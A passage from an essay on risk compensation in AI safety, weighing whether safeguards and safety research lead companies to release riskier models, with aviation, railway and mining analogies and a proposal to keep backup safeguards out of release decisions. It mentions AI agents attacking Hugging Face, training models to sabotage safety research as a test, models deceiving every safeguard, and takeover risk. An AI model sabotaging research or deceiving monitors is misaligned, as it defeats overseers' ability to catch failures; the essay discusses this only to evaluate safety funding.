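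Events since then support him. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models over safety concerns, which makes compensation more plausible than it was when Shah and Collman argued about it.

The reader also argued that if four companies think a model is too dangerous to release and a fifth doesn't, the fifth may release it. Much technical safety work, the reader said, makes this less likely by helping companies agree on how dangerous their systems are. Trammell replied that if so, concern about risk compensation is a reason to make sure safety work keeps helping companies agree.

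### Losing the warnings

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which gave AI companies stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. This lends some support to a 2026 argument that safety work can backfire by preventing such incidents. On this view, incidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, which leads to more safety work. That work prevents incidents, and awareness falls again. A charity that pays to prevent visible incidents may therefore achieve little, because the incidents would have led companies to do the work themselves.

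Safety work could even do harm if it mainly hides problems or prevents small ones before AI systems are able to take over the world. Once a takeover is possible, a serious failure may no longer serve as a warning. If safety is still inadequate by then, the best hope may be that earlier incidents have already persuaded governments to agree a treaty. The argument still supports strong safeguards from that point on.

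In its full form, this resembles Wilde's thermostat, with public alarm in place of the risk that drivers accept, and it has a similar weakness. If safety effort always relaxed when accidents became rare, airline deaths per boarding should not have fallen 39-fold. Investigators and regulators kept working between crashes, so aviation didn't need constant disasters to become safer.

Disasters sometimes lead to reform. Parliament required better railway brakes within months of the Armagh crash. But the owners of Wallsend colliery kept mining after the explosion of 1821, and a worse explosion followed. Small warnings may also lead companies to make fixes that prevent a larger, more persuasive warning, so doing less safety work won't necessarily produce a warning that changes policy.

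A bigger problem is that nobody knows when AI systems will be able to take over. Someone who leaves a danger in place to produce a warning might get a catastrophe instead, and even a contained incident can hurt people. Cooper gave anaesthetists a better way to learn by asking them about their mistakes, including ones that had harmed nobody. AI companies could similarly publish their near misses while still trying to prevent harm.

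### When only cautious companies adopt safeguards

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues instead that, without regulation, cautious companies will adopt new safeguards and slow down while reckless ones carry on ("P(doom)" is the probability of an AI catastrophe). The reckless companies then have better models, which attract investment and help to build the next generation, so a small lead could grow until the cautious companies hardly matter.

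The claim that safeguards slow companies down is probably the weakest part of the argument, as the post acknowledges. Some safety work makes a product better. American reactors had fewer emergency shutdowns as they produced more electricity, and an AI agent that follows instructions is more useful than one that doesn't. But some safeguards do take resources, such as the computing power OpenAI uses for monitoring.

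Railway history supports the need for enforcement. Many British companies installed the block system and better brakes voluntarily, but Parliament had to compel the rest, and it could do so only after the equipment had been invented. This history is therefore a stronger argument for adding advocacy than for cutting research, and the post itself expresses a preference against reducing research budgets.

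It also conflicts with Collman's argument. He fears that safety research will encourage careful companies to move faster, while the post's argument is that it will slow them down. Both effects could occur, but they would partly cancel out. A funder would need to know which effect is larger for a particular method, and there is little evidence on that.

### What each position would fund

Trammell offers several criteria for choosing work that is less likely to lead to compensation:

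- Choose areas in which developers will take a long time to use up the safety gain.
- Make systems that are already due for release safer, without doing as much for more capable ones that developers are holding back.
- When work mainly makes it safer to build more capable systems, prefer areas where decision-makers are less satisfied with life without AI.
- Prefer measures that work better than developers think they do.

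Ground-proximity warnings in aircraft fit Trammell's advice about existing systems, since they protect flights that would have happened anyway. Steel beams in car doors fit the last criterion, but AI researchers can't easily copy that example, because a company normally has to know about a safety method to use it. The criterion about life without AI is hard to apply. Trammell suggests that compensation might be stronger in the United States than in China because Americans are richer, but says the reverse is also possible.

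He also recommends considering work other than making systems safer. A policy can both require more safety and limit capabilities, and evaluations can show developers that a system is more dangerous than they thought. The table compares his advice with the other positions. Some entries are inferences, since nobody in these discussions ranked all the options.

| Position | Favours | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
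| Shah | Methods for building safer systems, including debate | Plans that depend on a ban or strict guarantees |
| Collman | Finding out how methods fail; fundamental research; coordination | Raising debate's scores on benchmarks |
| Trammell | Protecting systems already due for release; evaluations; capability limits | Work that mainly makes riskier systems releasable |
| Preserving warnings | Advocacy; treaty verification; ambitious research | Fixes that companies would soon make themselves |
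| Uneven adoption | Lobbying and enforceable rules | Safeguards that companies can ignore |

Shah and Collman disagree less about oversight methods than it seems. Collman wanted to know when debate would fail as an oversight method and thought he was unlikely to learn this from any existing research. Another commenter, Fabien Roger, suggested training AI systems to sabotage research in fields similar to AI safety and checking whether the safeguards still worked. Such tests would help Shah build a better method and could give Collman the evidence he wanted.

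People on several sides support evaluations because they can raise perceived risk as well as lower it. But passing one can reassure people too much. Collman objected to researchers adjusting a method until it passes their tests, because the tests are then no longer an independent check. A funder who worries about compensation should therefore keep some tests secret from the people developing the method.

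Protecting systems already due for release does well by Trammell's criteria, since the company has less chance to respond by releasing something riskier. It does worse if we want to preserve warnings, because it prevents the small incidents that might prompt action. The case for protection seems stronger than the case for preserving warnings, because its benefits don't depend on governments responding well to an incident. But companies have commercial reasons to do much of this work themselves, so a charity's money may add little.

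Collman favours fundamental research partly because he expects it to show how hard the problem is. He likes the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work and parts of "Guaranteed Safe AI", which aims to specify safe behaviour precisely enough to guarantee it. Shah thought there was far less than a 1% chance that anyone would soon build transformative AI with the strictest of these specifications. The research is also a concern under Trammell's criteria, because success might mainly help developers release very capable systems. However, fewer people work on the safety of those systems, so extra research is less likely to duplicate what companies would do anyway.

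The argument about uneven adoption is mainly a case for policy advocacy, which the argument about warnings also supports. Shah's low estimate for a complete ban doesn't count much against advocacy, because most rules would be far weaker than a ban. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that pessimism about technical work biases people towards strategies for gaining power. Collman replied that he would support other strategies if they worked, but that some constrained pursuit of power seemed necessary. Rules in aviation and nuclear power, and the later mining laws, limited how far organisations could exploit a safety gain, which gives funders another reason to support policy work.

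### Leaving a safeguard out of the release decision

Aviation's rule against counting ACAS suggests a way to use a safety method without letting it justify more risk. An AI company could ignore one of a model's safeguards when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release, then use that safeguard anyway. No AI company appears to have adopted such a rule, and how well it would work can only be inferred.

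Suppose a company accepts a 1% chance that a release will lead to a serious attack, and believes that its classifier stops 90% of attacks. If it takes the classifier into account when deciding what to release, it can release a model that would carry a 10% risk without the classifier. If the classifier actually stops only half of attacks, the risk is 5%. If the company leaves the classifier out of its decision, it can only release a model that carries a risk of at most 1% without the classifier, and stopping half of attacks cuts this to at most 0.5%.

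The rule would have a serious drawback if companies applied it to every safeguard. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public because of its classifiers, so the strictest version of the rule would have required the company to keep the model restricted. Controllers can keep aircraft apart without ACAS, but some AI models may have no adequate protection if their safeguards aren't counted.

A more practical rule would name certain safeguards as backups in advance. When deciding whether to release a model, a company might count its classifiers but not the monitor that reads the model's reasoning. It could also use debate to catch mistakes, but make its release decisions as if it weren't using debate. This would keep much of the benefit Shah expects and answer much of Collman's objection, because overconfidence in debate could no longer justify a riskier release.

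The rule would work only if the backup could still catch failures that got past the other safeguards. If a model could deceive all of them in the same way, the backup would add little. Outsiders would also need a fixed limit on risk and some way to check that the company wasn't counting the backup towards meeting it. A company would have less reason to pay for a safeguard that didn't help it release anything. ICAO dealt with that problem by making ACAS compulsory.
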